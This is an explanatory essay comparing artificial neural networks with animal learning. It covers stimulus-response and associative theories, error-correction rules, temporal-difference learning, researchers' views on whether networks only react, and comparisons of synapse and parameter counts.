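# How far neural networks are from animal intelligence, and whether they learn only stimulus-response links

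## The claim and the systems it compares

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units. They acquire their abilities from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules written by a programmer. Neural networks can recognise photographs, play games, translate, write software and prove theorems. Their inventors took the idea from the nervous system, and people have compared them with brains ever since. One common view is that networks only link stimuli to responses, as insects and other simple animals supposedly do, while dogs and humans do something more, which even a bigger network would lack.

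### How a network works

A unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. A popular choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function must be nonlinear because a chain of weighted sums, however long, is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers.

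The weights and constants are the network's parameters. People often compare a weight to a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell acts on another. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador counts N constants and N² weights in a network where each of N units connects to every unit. Such a network with a thousand units has about a million parameters, nearly all of them weights.

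Training sets the parameters, normally starting from random values. It needs a loss, a formula that gives a larger number the worse the network's output is. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network might have a single weight, w = 1, and multiply its input by w. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many times, on batch after batch of examples, adjusting billions of parameters at once.

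Inference is the use of the trained network to produce outputs from inputs. The parameters normally don't change during inference. A chatbot may seem to pick up a user's preferences during a conversation because the earlier messages are part of its current input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The word "learning" complicates comparisons between neural networks and animals because researchers in the two fields use it differently. Zador points out that psychologists and neuroscientists use it to mean a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. For network researchers, it means extracting statistical regularities from data and encoding them in parameters. A dog learns as it goes about its life, whereas a typical network is trained before it is used.

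### Four kinds of system

People who talk about "neural networks" in this debate may have any of four rather different things in mind.

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a label. Training uses pairs, such as a photograph and the word "giraffe", and aims to find parameters that also give the right label for new photographs.

A reinforcement-learning agent takes actions, in a game or with a robot's limbs, and uses the rewards it receives to learn which actions to take. Rewards often come late. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun gives the example of board games, where nobody knows whether a sequence of moves was good until the game is over. Training then has to use the result to correct the value the network gave each earlier position.

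A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict the next piece of text. The set of possible pieces is finite, so the network can assign a probability to each. Developers then usually train the model further on feedback. People rate many of its outputs, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead.

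An LLM agent is a language model inside a loop. Ordinary software checks the model's text for commands, such as to run a search or a program. It carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and the loop may run for hours.

### The argument

Set out in full, the low ranking of networks rests on four premises.

1. Networks learn only stimulus-response links, meaning direct links from a present stimulus to a response, which feedback strengthens or weakens.
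2. Insects do roughly the same.
3. Dogs and humans do something different in kind.
4. Enlarging a network does not supply the difference.

If all four hold, today's networks stand about where insects do, and larger ones will stand there as well.

Each premise needs its own evidence. If insects do more than react, the comparison with them would fail even if networks were limited to stimulus-response links. The argument also depends heavily on dogs being "different in kind" from insects. If a dog merely does more of what a fly does, then growth might be what a network needs, and the premise about size loses most of its support. That premise concerns only size, so someone can accept it and still expect a network with a separate memory or a planning component to do what dogs do.

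The first premise is also ambiguous. It may describe how training works, by strengthening and weakening connections, or what the trained network ends up doing. These are separate matters, since a crude method of adjustment could in principle produce an elaborate mechanism, as evolution has done.

### Who has said what

The researchers whose remarks lend this argument its authority each hold only part of it.

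Brandon Rohrer came closest to the first premise in a talk at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, Rohrer argued that existing approaches map one set of inputs to one action. Rohrer's main evidence was Atari video games, where networks far outplayed people when the current screen determined the right action but did terribly when a game called for a series of actions. Programs of the time did plan ahead in chess and Go, but Rohrer credited that to tree search, a conventional procedure that explores possible sequences of moves, and not to the networks. Rohrer also criticized how networks handle changes of setting, saying that a self-driving car trained in the United States would probably need more than a five-minute lesson before it could drive in Britain.

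In the talk, Rohrer judged neural networks against human performance and did not compare them with insects or dogs. The talk described the networks of 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Rohrer knew of no general way at the time to get planning out of deep networks alone, but this does not prove that none exists.

Zador brought in the animals three years later. Nobody, he wrote, could build a machine capable of building a nest, stalking prey or loading a dishwasher. AI was in many ways far from the intelligence of a dog or a mouse, "or even of a spider", and merely scaling up current methods did not look likely to change that. This is the fourth premise almost word for word. The second and third get no help from him, however. Zador puts the spider ahead of the machines along with the dog. Most of what insects do is, in his account, innate, and so not a matter of learned links at all. As for a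 difference in kind among animals, he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he suspects that the distance from mouse to human is much smaller than the distance from AI to mouse. (His own explanation of animal ability appeals to wiring that the genome encodes.)

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep networks, has kept up the comparison the longest. In 2023, Citi Newsroom reported him saying that AI could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, a task he thought a ten-year-old could learn in ten minutes. He concluded that AI was missing something big, even for the intelligence of a dog. In a lecture covered by Columbia Engineering while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, he used a house cat for the comparison. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build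 another kind of system. In a July 2026 BBC interview, which appears in Sigmalive's *The future of AI*, he said that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat, and that LLMs are not a path even to "animal-like intelligence". In Paris the same month, he said that no machine can do what a house cat can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

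LeCun objects to LLMs and to the belief that scaling them up will be enough, but not to neural networks in general. The architecture he proposes in place of LLMs is itself a neural network. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day match humans in every domain. He also doesn't distinguish between dogs and lesser animals, and uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the sort of intelligence that animals and humans share.

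Other prominent figures disagree with him about LLMs, or agree for different reasons. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expected models to reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. None of these criticisms amounts to saying that networks only react.

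### Two charges that people run together

Press accounts tend to blend LeCun's complaint that language models do not understand the physical world with the stimulus-response complaint that networks merely react. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, for instance, describes LLMs as running on "digital reflexes" and soon afterwards as lacking any concept of physical reality, as though these were one defect.

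Whether a system only reacts to its inputs and whether it has an animal's abilities are separate questions. A chess program that searches through possible continuations and compares the results does more than react, but it contains no information about the fact that a dropped chess piece falls. A simple controller that turns a robot's joint angles straight into motor commands only reacts, yet it can keep the robot on its feet.

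The two charges also rest on different evidence. LeCun often argues from quantities of data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported one version of his argument on 30 November. In it, a typical LLM trains on 20 trillion or more tokens, the word-sized pieces into which software cuts text. Counting about three bytes per token, he estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve has carried about two megabytes a second to the brain, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. LeCun infers that text alone can never yield human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, and LeCun grants that video is highly redundant. The argument concerns what a network has had the chance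 to learn about, and a count of bytes can't show whether what it does learn takes the form of stimulus-response links.

The two charges overlap on planning. LeCun wants machines to have a world model, an internal representation that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. An agent with such a model can try out actions internally and pick one for its predicted result. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. If he is right, almost all of them act without predicting the consequences, which is very close to what the stimulus-response charge alleges.

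In the conversation with Manyika, he put the point more carefully. He said that a "pure" LLM performs no search, but that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network choose among them, which he counts as a very primitive kind of search. Rohrer had made a similar distinction between the network and the search procedure ten years earlier. This distinction leaves open whether a network could learn to do some of the searching itself during training.

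### What AI systems do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two Lean organisations certified it the next day. Earlier in the year Jarred Sumner, an engineer also at Anthropic, had Claude agents translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into another programming language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and that repairing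 some 1,600 errors took roughly another twelve hours. LeCun calls LLMs extremely good at coding and mathematics, which he attributes to the problems being well defined. But the BBC found in July that training robots to iron or to stack a dishwasher was still difficult and costly.

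## What stimulus-response learning is, and whether networks are limited to it

The theory that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses goes back to the 1890s, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat lifted a lever or turned a button. A cat would try many movements until one worked, and over many trials it got out sooner. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, explained this by the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation and satisfaction follows, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, so the animal is more likely to respond the same way next time. Discomfort weakens the connection. To avoid guessing at a cat's feelings, he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

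Thorndike added a law of exercise, by which repetition also strengthens a connection, and held that the two laws "account for all learning", including human reasoning. He denied that the idea of an act's result could replace the connection. On his account, the sight of the box makes a cat turn the button, and earlier escapes only strengthened that connection. Expecting the door to open plays no part. This is stimulus-response learning in the strict sense, in which the learner stores nothing about the outcome. Thorndike placed the connections in the synapses, so they are easy to compare to a network's weights.

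### Links between events

Psychologists now use the term operant conditioning for learning from the consequences of one's actions. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied a different procedure, classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, in which the animal's behaviour has no effect on what happens. He sounded a bell and then gave a dog meat powder, which makes dogs salivate without any training. After enough pairings, the bell alone made the dog salivate.

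There are two ways to describe what Pavlov's dog learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, by Mandelbaum and Millière, presents it as a direct link from the bell to salivation. Alternatively, the bell may bring the food to mind, and the thought of food may start the saliva. In that case the dog has linked two events, and it salivates because it expects food. As long as the same food keeps coming, the dog drools either way. The difference would show only if something happened to the food, for instance if the dog fell ill after eating it somewhere else. A dog with only the direct link would still salivate at the bell, whereas a dog that expected the food might not.

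An association is a learned link between any two represented events, and a stimulus-response link is one kind. Showing that a system learns by association therefore does not show that it learns only stimulus-response links, though people arguing about neural networks often assume it does.

### Learning from error

Early theorists thought that two things become associated if they occur together often enough. In 1969 the psychologist Leon Kamin reported an experiment that contradicted this, in which a light "blocked" rats from learning about a tone. He first taught the rats that the light meant a shock was coming. Then he sounded the tone along with the light, and the shock followed every time. When he later played the tone alone, the rats showed little sign of having learned anything about it.

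Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner accounted for blocking in 1972 with a rule that Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes as a form of error correction. The animal compares what it expected with what happened, and adjusts its expectation by a fixed fraction of the difference:

ΔV = k(λ − V)

V is how strongly the signal predicts the outcome. ΔV is the change in V on one trial, λ is the highest V that the outcome can support, and k is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

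Suppose k is 0.2, λ is 1 and V starts at 0. On the first pairing the error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. The error is now 0.8, so the second pairing adds 0.16 and brings V to 0.36. Each pairing reduces the error by a fifth, so learning is fast at first and then levels off. V reaches about 0.89 after ten pairings and 0.99 after twenty.

When several signals occur together, the animal's expectation is the sum of their strengths, and the same error updates each strength. This produces blocking when a new tone is added to a fully trained light. The light has a strength of 1 and the tone has 0, so together they predict 1. The shock arrives as predicted, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the tone gains no strength, however often the trial is repeated. If the light and the tone had both been new, each would have gained 0.2 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and ended up near 0.5.

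The rule also led to a counterintuitive prediction. If a light and a sound are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together and followed by the usual food, the combined prediction is 2 and the error is −1. Both signals should therefore lose strength even though food followed them. Lattal and Nakajima tested this prediction in Rescorla's laboratory with rats that had learned to poke their heads into a food tray. Afterwards, the rats responded far less to the sound that had gone through the combined trials than to a control sound that had not.

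Rescorla nonetheless calls the rule "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". If the food stops coming, λ becomes 0 and V should shrink towards 0. But Pavlov had already found that a response that has died out comes back very quickly when the food does, so some of the original learning must have survived. Some of Rescorla's later experiments also suggest that the V values of two signals trained together don't always change by the same amount, although under the rule they should.

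The formula doesn't specify what the link connects. It could describe a link from the bell to the food or from the bell to the saliva. So a learner can correct its errors in small steps, exactly as the rule describes, without being a stimulus-response learner.

### The same rule in a network

The simplest neural network has one layer. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is 1 if a certain signal is present and 0 if it is absent. Call the correct output t. Gradient descent on the squared error, (t − y)², changes each weight by

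Δwᵢ = k(t − y)xᵢ

The calculation also produces a factor of 2, which k can absorb. This is the delta rule, which engineers developed for their own purposes around 1960. Replacing the weights with strengths and t with λ gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An absent signal has x = 0, so its weight doesn't change. The one-weight network used above to illustrate gradient descent followed the same formula. Its error was 4 and its input was 2, so a k of 0.1 gives its step of 0.8.

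Rescorla pointed out in 1988 that the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the delta rule were "virtually identical". According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, a review from the 1990s, equivalence to the Rescorla-Wagner model had become a benchmark for neural networks, and modellers often achieved it by building in the delta rule.

The match is exact only for a single layer, which is limited in what it can learn. Suppose that food follows a light alone and a tone alone, but never the two together. The light and the tone each need a weight of 1, so the network predicts 2 when both are present, when it should predict 0. No choice of weights gets all three cases right. A middle layer solves the problem if one of its units becomes active only when both signals are on, and has a weight of −2 to the output. Researchers studying animal learning found that they needed something similar. In 1987,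 John Pearce proposed that animals represent a whole combination of stimuli as a single unit, which can form its own associations.

In a deep network, nobody has to add such units by hand. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error, and training adjusts the weights accordingly in small steps, as in the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner model. But the layers between input and output may come to represent something that the earlier model could not represent.

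### Rewards that come late

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single moment. This is a drawback because most rewards come some time after the act that produced them. Thorndike had recognized this difficulty. He thought a cat would soon learn to turn a button if the door opened a second later, but would almost certainly never learn it if the door took 500 seconds to open.

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, gets around the delay by using later predictions to correct earlier ones. Whenever the learner passes from one situation to the next, it updates the value of the situation it has just left:

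V(now) ← V(now) + k[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a light is followed by a tone and then by food worth 1, with k at 0.2 and γ at 1, the tone's value rises to 0.2 on the first run. The light's value stays at 0 because the tone's value was still 0 when the tone came on. On the second run the light rises to 0.04 and the tone to 0.36, and on the third they reach 0.104 and 0.488. The value spreads backwards from the food to the earliest signal that predicts it. In a board game, the value of each position moves in the same way towards the value of the next position.

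The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. It is positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when the learner fully expected it, and negative when an expected reward does not arrive. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons closely follows this quantity. Mandelbaum and Millière report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that researchers still dispute whether dopamine carries the error signal of temporal-difference learning.

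An agent can also use the method to choose actions. In the simplest version, called model-free, the agent stores a number for how good each action has been in each situation, and it usually takes the action with the highest number. The number doesn't indicate whether the action leads to food, water or points on a screen. Model-free learning is about as close as AI gets to the way Thorndike's cat learned, and the Atari-playing networks that Rohrer criticised in 2016 were of this type. Model-based agents also learn what their actions lead to. Mandelbaum and Millière think that such agents stretch the idea of association further than anything else in reinforcement learning, since a model of an environment is hardly a collection of unstructured pairs.

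### Rothschild's argument

Model-free game players may be the best case for the charge that neural networks learn only stimulus-response links. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that nearly all the rest of AI also learns in a broadly associationist way, but that we can infer surprisingly little from this about what it has learned.

He begins with supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, as image classifiers do. He thinks the labels matter because they let the system score and correct its current guess, whether or not a person supplied them.

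Under this wider notion, he finds supervised learning in systems that seem to have little in common. A language model guesses the next token of a text, and the token that actually comes next is the label. The usual image generators, diffusion models, train on pictures to which the developers have added random noise. The network predicts the noise, and the label is the noise they added. After training, the network can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. In a game-playing program that uses temporal-difference learning, the estimate for a later position is the label for an earlier one.

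Rothschild accepts that almost any learning problem can be given some sort of score, so the fact that a problem can be described as supervised learning is of no interest by itself. He finds it significant that networks can learn from the scores in so many cases, which nobody could have taken for granted.

Rothschild then turns to associationism, an old family of theories that explain learning as the formation of associations. Many associationists believed that a single learning rule applies to every subject matter, and that learning is gradual and driven by error. Deep networks are trained in this way. Their training also involves no explicit symbolic inference, which associationists likewise left out of their accounts of learning. He concludes that today's AI gives "modest but genuine" support to associationism about learning.

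Finally, he separates training from inference. "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist", he writes. When a language model works through a hard problem step by step, the process looks to him much more like reasoning than conditioning, even though slow adjustment of the parameters made it possible. He also points out that networks' success depends on structures that no associationist foresaw, such as the convolutional network, which processes every small patch of an image in the same way.

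One of the weaker steps in this argument is the idea of a single learning rule for every subject, which describes fairly well how engineers train networks but fits animals less well. In 1966, Garcia and Koelling gave rats water that either tasted sweet or came with a flash and a noise, then either shocked the rats or made them ill. The rats easily connected the taste with illness and the flash and noise with shock, but hardly learned the other two combinations. Rothschild's view allows for this, since he accepts that a general learning mechanism may work together with innate biases, but the more of those biases an animal needs, the less the general mechanism explains.

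Whether networks learn by association also depends partly on how broadly the term is defined. Mandelbaum and Millière report that critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel think error correction abandons associationism, whose whole appeal was its simplicity. Defenders see error correction as a refinement of the theory.

A difference in feedback matters more to the stimulus-response charge. Thorndike's cat finds out only how well its own response worked, so if it never touches the button, it learns nothing about what the button does. A language model in its first stage of training receives the correct answer whatever it guessed. After "the capital of France is", training makes "Paris" more likely even if the model had assigned it almost no probability. This is error correction, but not the law of effect. The later training on feedback comes much closer to operant conditioning.

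Rothschild supports his final step mainly by how trained models appear to behave, but a model might use stored patterns to produce text that resembles reasoning. Meta-reinforcement learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a firmer example. Researchers train a network slowly, by reward, on a long series of related tasks, until it can adapt to a new task of the same family within a few trials, through changes in its internal activity. The slow training has produced a second, faster way of learning, so adjusting weights by reward can build something other than a set of fixed reactions. Finding out whether it has done so in a given language model requires looking inside that model, and researchers have begun to find networks that plan.

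The claim that networks learn only stimulus-response links roughly describes training in model-free reinforcement learning, but it fits other training methods only loosely. Nothing about how a network is trained implies that the trained network contains only such links.

### Sutton's squirrels

Richard Sutton disputes that animals learn the way networks do. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". In his view, animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and never get examples of the behaviour they should produce. Even human infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone providing a target for those movements.

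Rothschild concedes that animals don't get labelled examples from nature, but replies that they may make their own. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input, and the input that follows serves as the right answer. The work on dopamine suggests that brains also learn to predict reward by something like temporal-difference learning, which likewise corrects each prediction using what comes next.

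This is a good but limited reply, and Sutton would find it hard to reject, because temporal-difference learning is his own method and he named prediction and trial and error as the basic processes of animal learning in the same interview. The two men seem to agree that animals learn from prediction errors, but Sutton uses the term "supervised learning" only for learning from examples of desired behaviour.

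But part of Sutton's objection still stands. A squirrel that jumps for a branch learns whether the branch holds, whereas a language model in its first stage of training is trained on what a person wrote next, so Sutton thinks it learns to predict what people would say and not what will happen. He concluded that such models have no real goals and that nothing surprises them. When Patel brought up models trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems, Sutton allowed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought learning how the physical world responds was very different. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

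Sutton ranks LLMs low because he thinks they lack the trial-and-error learning of animals. People sometimes cite him to support the low ranking of networks, but his criticism is almost the opposite of the usual stimulus-response charge, which is that networks learn only by trial and error.

### Associations formed during inference

Language models can also form associations through in-context learning. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, studied this in six small open models of between one and nine billion parameters. They repeatedly fed each model a pair of related or unrelated tokens, then gave it the first token and checked whether it predicted the second. The parameters stayed fixed and there was no reward. Accuracy rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. In two of the models it later fell, after about 40 repetitions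 in one and 3,000 in the other, for reasons that remain unclear.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what happened inside the models. For each token in its context, a network's last hidden layer produces a long list of numbers. The similarity of two such lists can be measured on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Kolling and colleagues picked pairs at 17 levels of starting similarity, from 0.1 to 0.95. Once accuracy had levelled off, pairs that began far apart had moved closer together, very similar pairs had changed little, and pairs that started between 0.55 and 0.75 had moved apart. Earlier brain scans of people learning pairs of pictures had also shown moderately similar items moving apart in one region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In the models, the tokens separated more when the second one resembled many other possible continuations,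 which suggests that competition among continuations may play a role.

If learning did nothing but strengthen the connection between the two items, all the pairs should have drawn together, so the models were doing something more complicated. Still, the task was very easy, as a model could get it right by copying what came after the token last time. And a language model's prediction of the next event is also its response. The experiment therefore can't tell us whether a model had linked the first token to an expected event or to the act of producing the second token. It does rule out that feedback had strengthened the new link, because the models got no feedback while they learned it. (Their general ability to pick up patterns of this kind did come from earlier training.)

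### When the stimulus is the whole past

A language model's next token depends on its entire input, which may run to many thousands of words. If all of that counts as the stimulus, the model maps a stimulus to a response. But so does any agent, if everything that has ever happened to it counts as the stimulus and whatever it does next counts as the response.

If a stimulus may include the whole past, the claim that networks only map stimuli to responses is true but trivial, because it is equally true of human beings. A person's behavior could in principle be written as a giant lookup table with one row for every possible history of her life. Each row would pair everything she had seen, heard and felt up to some moment with what she would do next, or the odds of each thing she might do. A machine that looked up the right row at every moment would behave just as she does, yet it would contain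 only pairs of stimuli and responses.

Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models handle far longer inputs, so they can't be storing a row for each. They must compute their answers by some method that exploits regularities in the text, but we can't infer the method from the size of the table. It could be a crude comparison with similar texts, or it could involve a detailed model of the situation the text describes.

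A table filled in by experience would also have a blank row for every history that had not yet occurred, and no complete history occurs twice. A stimulus-response learner therefore needs some way of treating a new situation as the same as an old one. Thorndike proposed a "law of assimilation or analogy", by which a new situation calls up the response that belongs to a similar one. But then almost everything depends on what counts as similar. Mandelbaum and Millière point to an experiment in which rats received shocks both with a tone and without it, and learned to connect the shocks with the room. When every shock came with a tone, the rats connected the shocks with the tone and ignored the room, though it had been present just as often. So an experimenter can't tell from the apparatus what the rat treats as "the situation".

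Thorndike also loosened the idea by letting thoughts count as stimuli. He explained how a man might take off his hat in church on seeing others do so. The sight calls up the thought "hat off", and he has learned to respond to that thought by removing his hat. But if thoughts can be stimuli, a man who considers two plans, imagines how each would turn out and picks the better one is also just following a chain of stimulus-response links. The theory then rules nothing out, and Thorndike's denial that the idea of a result can guide action loses its force.

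The standard terminology of reinforcement learning can lead to the same mistake. An agent's "policy" is a mapping from situations to actions, so every agent has one, whether or not it plans ahead.

The claim that an animal or network learns only stimulus-response links is meaningful only if such links are defined narrowly. The stimulus must be present, the link between stimulus and response must be direct, feedback must have formed the link, and the link must carry no information about the outcome. Each of these conditions could turn out to be false of a given animal or network, so the claim can be tested.

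### Four tests

To test whether animals or networks learn only stimulus-response links, an experiment must give them the chance to learn something else. Balkenius (1994), in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how the psychologists who took stimulus-response links for granted kept simplifying their apparatus, from a small copy of the hedge maze at Hampton Court to the Skinner box, in which a rat can press a lever or not press it. There was nothing else in the box to learn, so no result could count against their assumption. A proper test must also include a case that the subject's training didn't cover, because otherwise a stored response might be enough. This is hard to ensure with language models, because their training data may include descriptions of the test.

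One way to test whether networks learn only stimulus-response links is to look for learning without reward. If links form only through feedback, an animal that explores a building and finds nothing of value should be no better at finding food placed there later. Rats in mazes provided early evidence that animals do benefit from such exploration. Unrewarded learning is harder to define for networks, because each adjustment of their parameters reduces some measure of error. The fairest tests are cases where a network makes new use of information that it received in its input after training, or that it was never trained to report.

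Another possible test is to change the outcome. An experimenter could teach a rat to press a lever for a certain food, then make it ill with that food somewhere else. A pure stimulus-response learner would keep pressing, because the illness doesn't affect its link between the lever and pressing. A rat that pressed in order to get the food could stop at once. The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test, because even a stimulus-response learner might stop if pressing produced food it now disliked.

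It is harder to find out whether a system compares future consequences. Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes, and something changes far along one of them, out of its sight. An agent with only stimulus-response links takes whichever turn has the stronger link. An agent that knows about the change and works out where each route leads can choose differently the first time. If a network has trained on millions of similar problems, its behaviour alone may not show whether it compares consequences, since it may have stored a good first move for most of them. But researchers can also search its internal activity for representations of the later steps, alter them, and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

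The remaining test is whether a learner can respond to something that is no longer present. A cat sees a mouse run behind one of two rocks, and a moment later it sees only the rocks. The view is the same whichever way the mouse went, so a link from the present stimulus would produce the same response in both cases. Experimenters can turn the cat round so that it can't find the mouse just by staying pointed in the right direction. If it still goes to the correct rock, it has kept some information about the mouse. A language model has an unfair advantage because the sentence about the mouse is still in its input, so the text has to leave the final position unstated. For example, the text might describe someone dropping a coin into a cup, carrying the cup to the kitchen and tipping it over the sink, and the model has to work out where the coin is.

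## Brain size, and what insects do with about a million neurons

People who put neural networks on a level with insects may be thinking of size, behaviour, or both. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering how honeybees communicate, connected the two when he wrote that a bee's brain is the size of a grass seed and "is not made for thinking" (reprinted in National Geographic's *Secrets of the bees*). Size seems easier to compare than behaviour.

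### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The fruit fly has the most exact neuron count of any animal with a sizeable brain. In October 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues in the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. An earlier team had cut the brain into about 7,000 slices and photographed each with an electron microscope. Software traced every neuron from slice to slice, and hundreds of people corrected its mistakes.

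Nobody has traced a whole dog or human brain, so researchers estimate the number of neurons. They dissolve the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count them in small samples. This method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human and about 2.3 billion for a dog, including about 530 million in the dog's cerebral cortex. Synapse counts are rougher. In 2003 Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has about 150 trillion synapses, or 7,000 per neuron. There seems to be no such estimate for dogs, but if their cortical neurons also have 7,000 synapses each, a dog's cortex has about 3.7 trillion.

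A network's parameter count is exact, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the counts for their leading models, so the networks in the table are older or have public parameters. The rows are ordered from the fewest synapses or parameters to the most.

| System | Neurons | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari-playing network (2015) | – | 1.7 million parameters |
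| Fruit fly | 139,255 | about 50 million synapses |
| AlexNet, an image classifier (2012) | – | 60 million parameters |
| Honeybee or bumblebee | about 1 million | very roughly 1 billion synapses |
| GPT-3, a language model (2020) | – | 175 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model (2024) | – | 671 billion parameters |
| Kimi K2, a language model (2025) | – | 1 trillion parameters |
| Dog | about 2.3 billion | perhaps 4 trillion synapses in the cortex |
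| Human | about 86 billion | about 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex |

If one parameter counts as one synapse, a network with a trillion parameters has 20,000 times as many synapses as a fly's brain and 1,000 times as many as a bee's. It has about a quarter as many as a dog's cortex and 1/150 as many as the human neocortex.

Now suppose that a synapse is worth ten parameters. The trillion parameters are then equivalent to 100 billion synapses, which is close to common estimates for the cortex of a mouse. That is still a hundred times as many synapses as in a bee's brain, but only about a thirty-seventh as many as in a dog's cortex and a 1,500th as many as in a human's. For the network to equal the bee's brain, a synapse would have to be worth a thousand parameters.

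The comparison with insects once fit the networks' size. The Atari-playing networks that Rohrer criticised in 2016 had about a thirtieth as many parameters as a fly has synapses, and AlexNet, the classifier that started the boom in deep learning, had about as many as the fly. In 2020, GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses.

Many recent language models use only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, consists largely of separate blocks, and a small component selects a few of them to process each token. About 32 billion parameters are active each time, and counting only those would make K2 the size of 32 bee brains. But the total is probably the fairer figure, because we count all of a brain's neurons even though only a small share fire strongly at any moment.

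### What a synapse is worth

The units in artificial neural networks are based on a very simple model of the neuron. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Real neurons are more complicated. A large neuron in the cortex receives its inputs on a tree of branches, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much greater effect than the same inputs spread over several.

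David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity in 2021 by asking how big a network it takes to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron in a rat's cortex, with about 1,300 synapses. They fed it random inputs, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict those times to within a millisecond. Good predictions took networks of five to eight layers, such as one with seven layers of 128 units each. When the researchers removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with a single middle layer was enough. Much of the neuron's complexity therefore came from this one type of receptor, whose effect grows disproportionately when neighbouring synapses are active.

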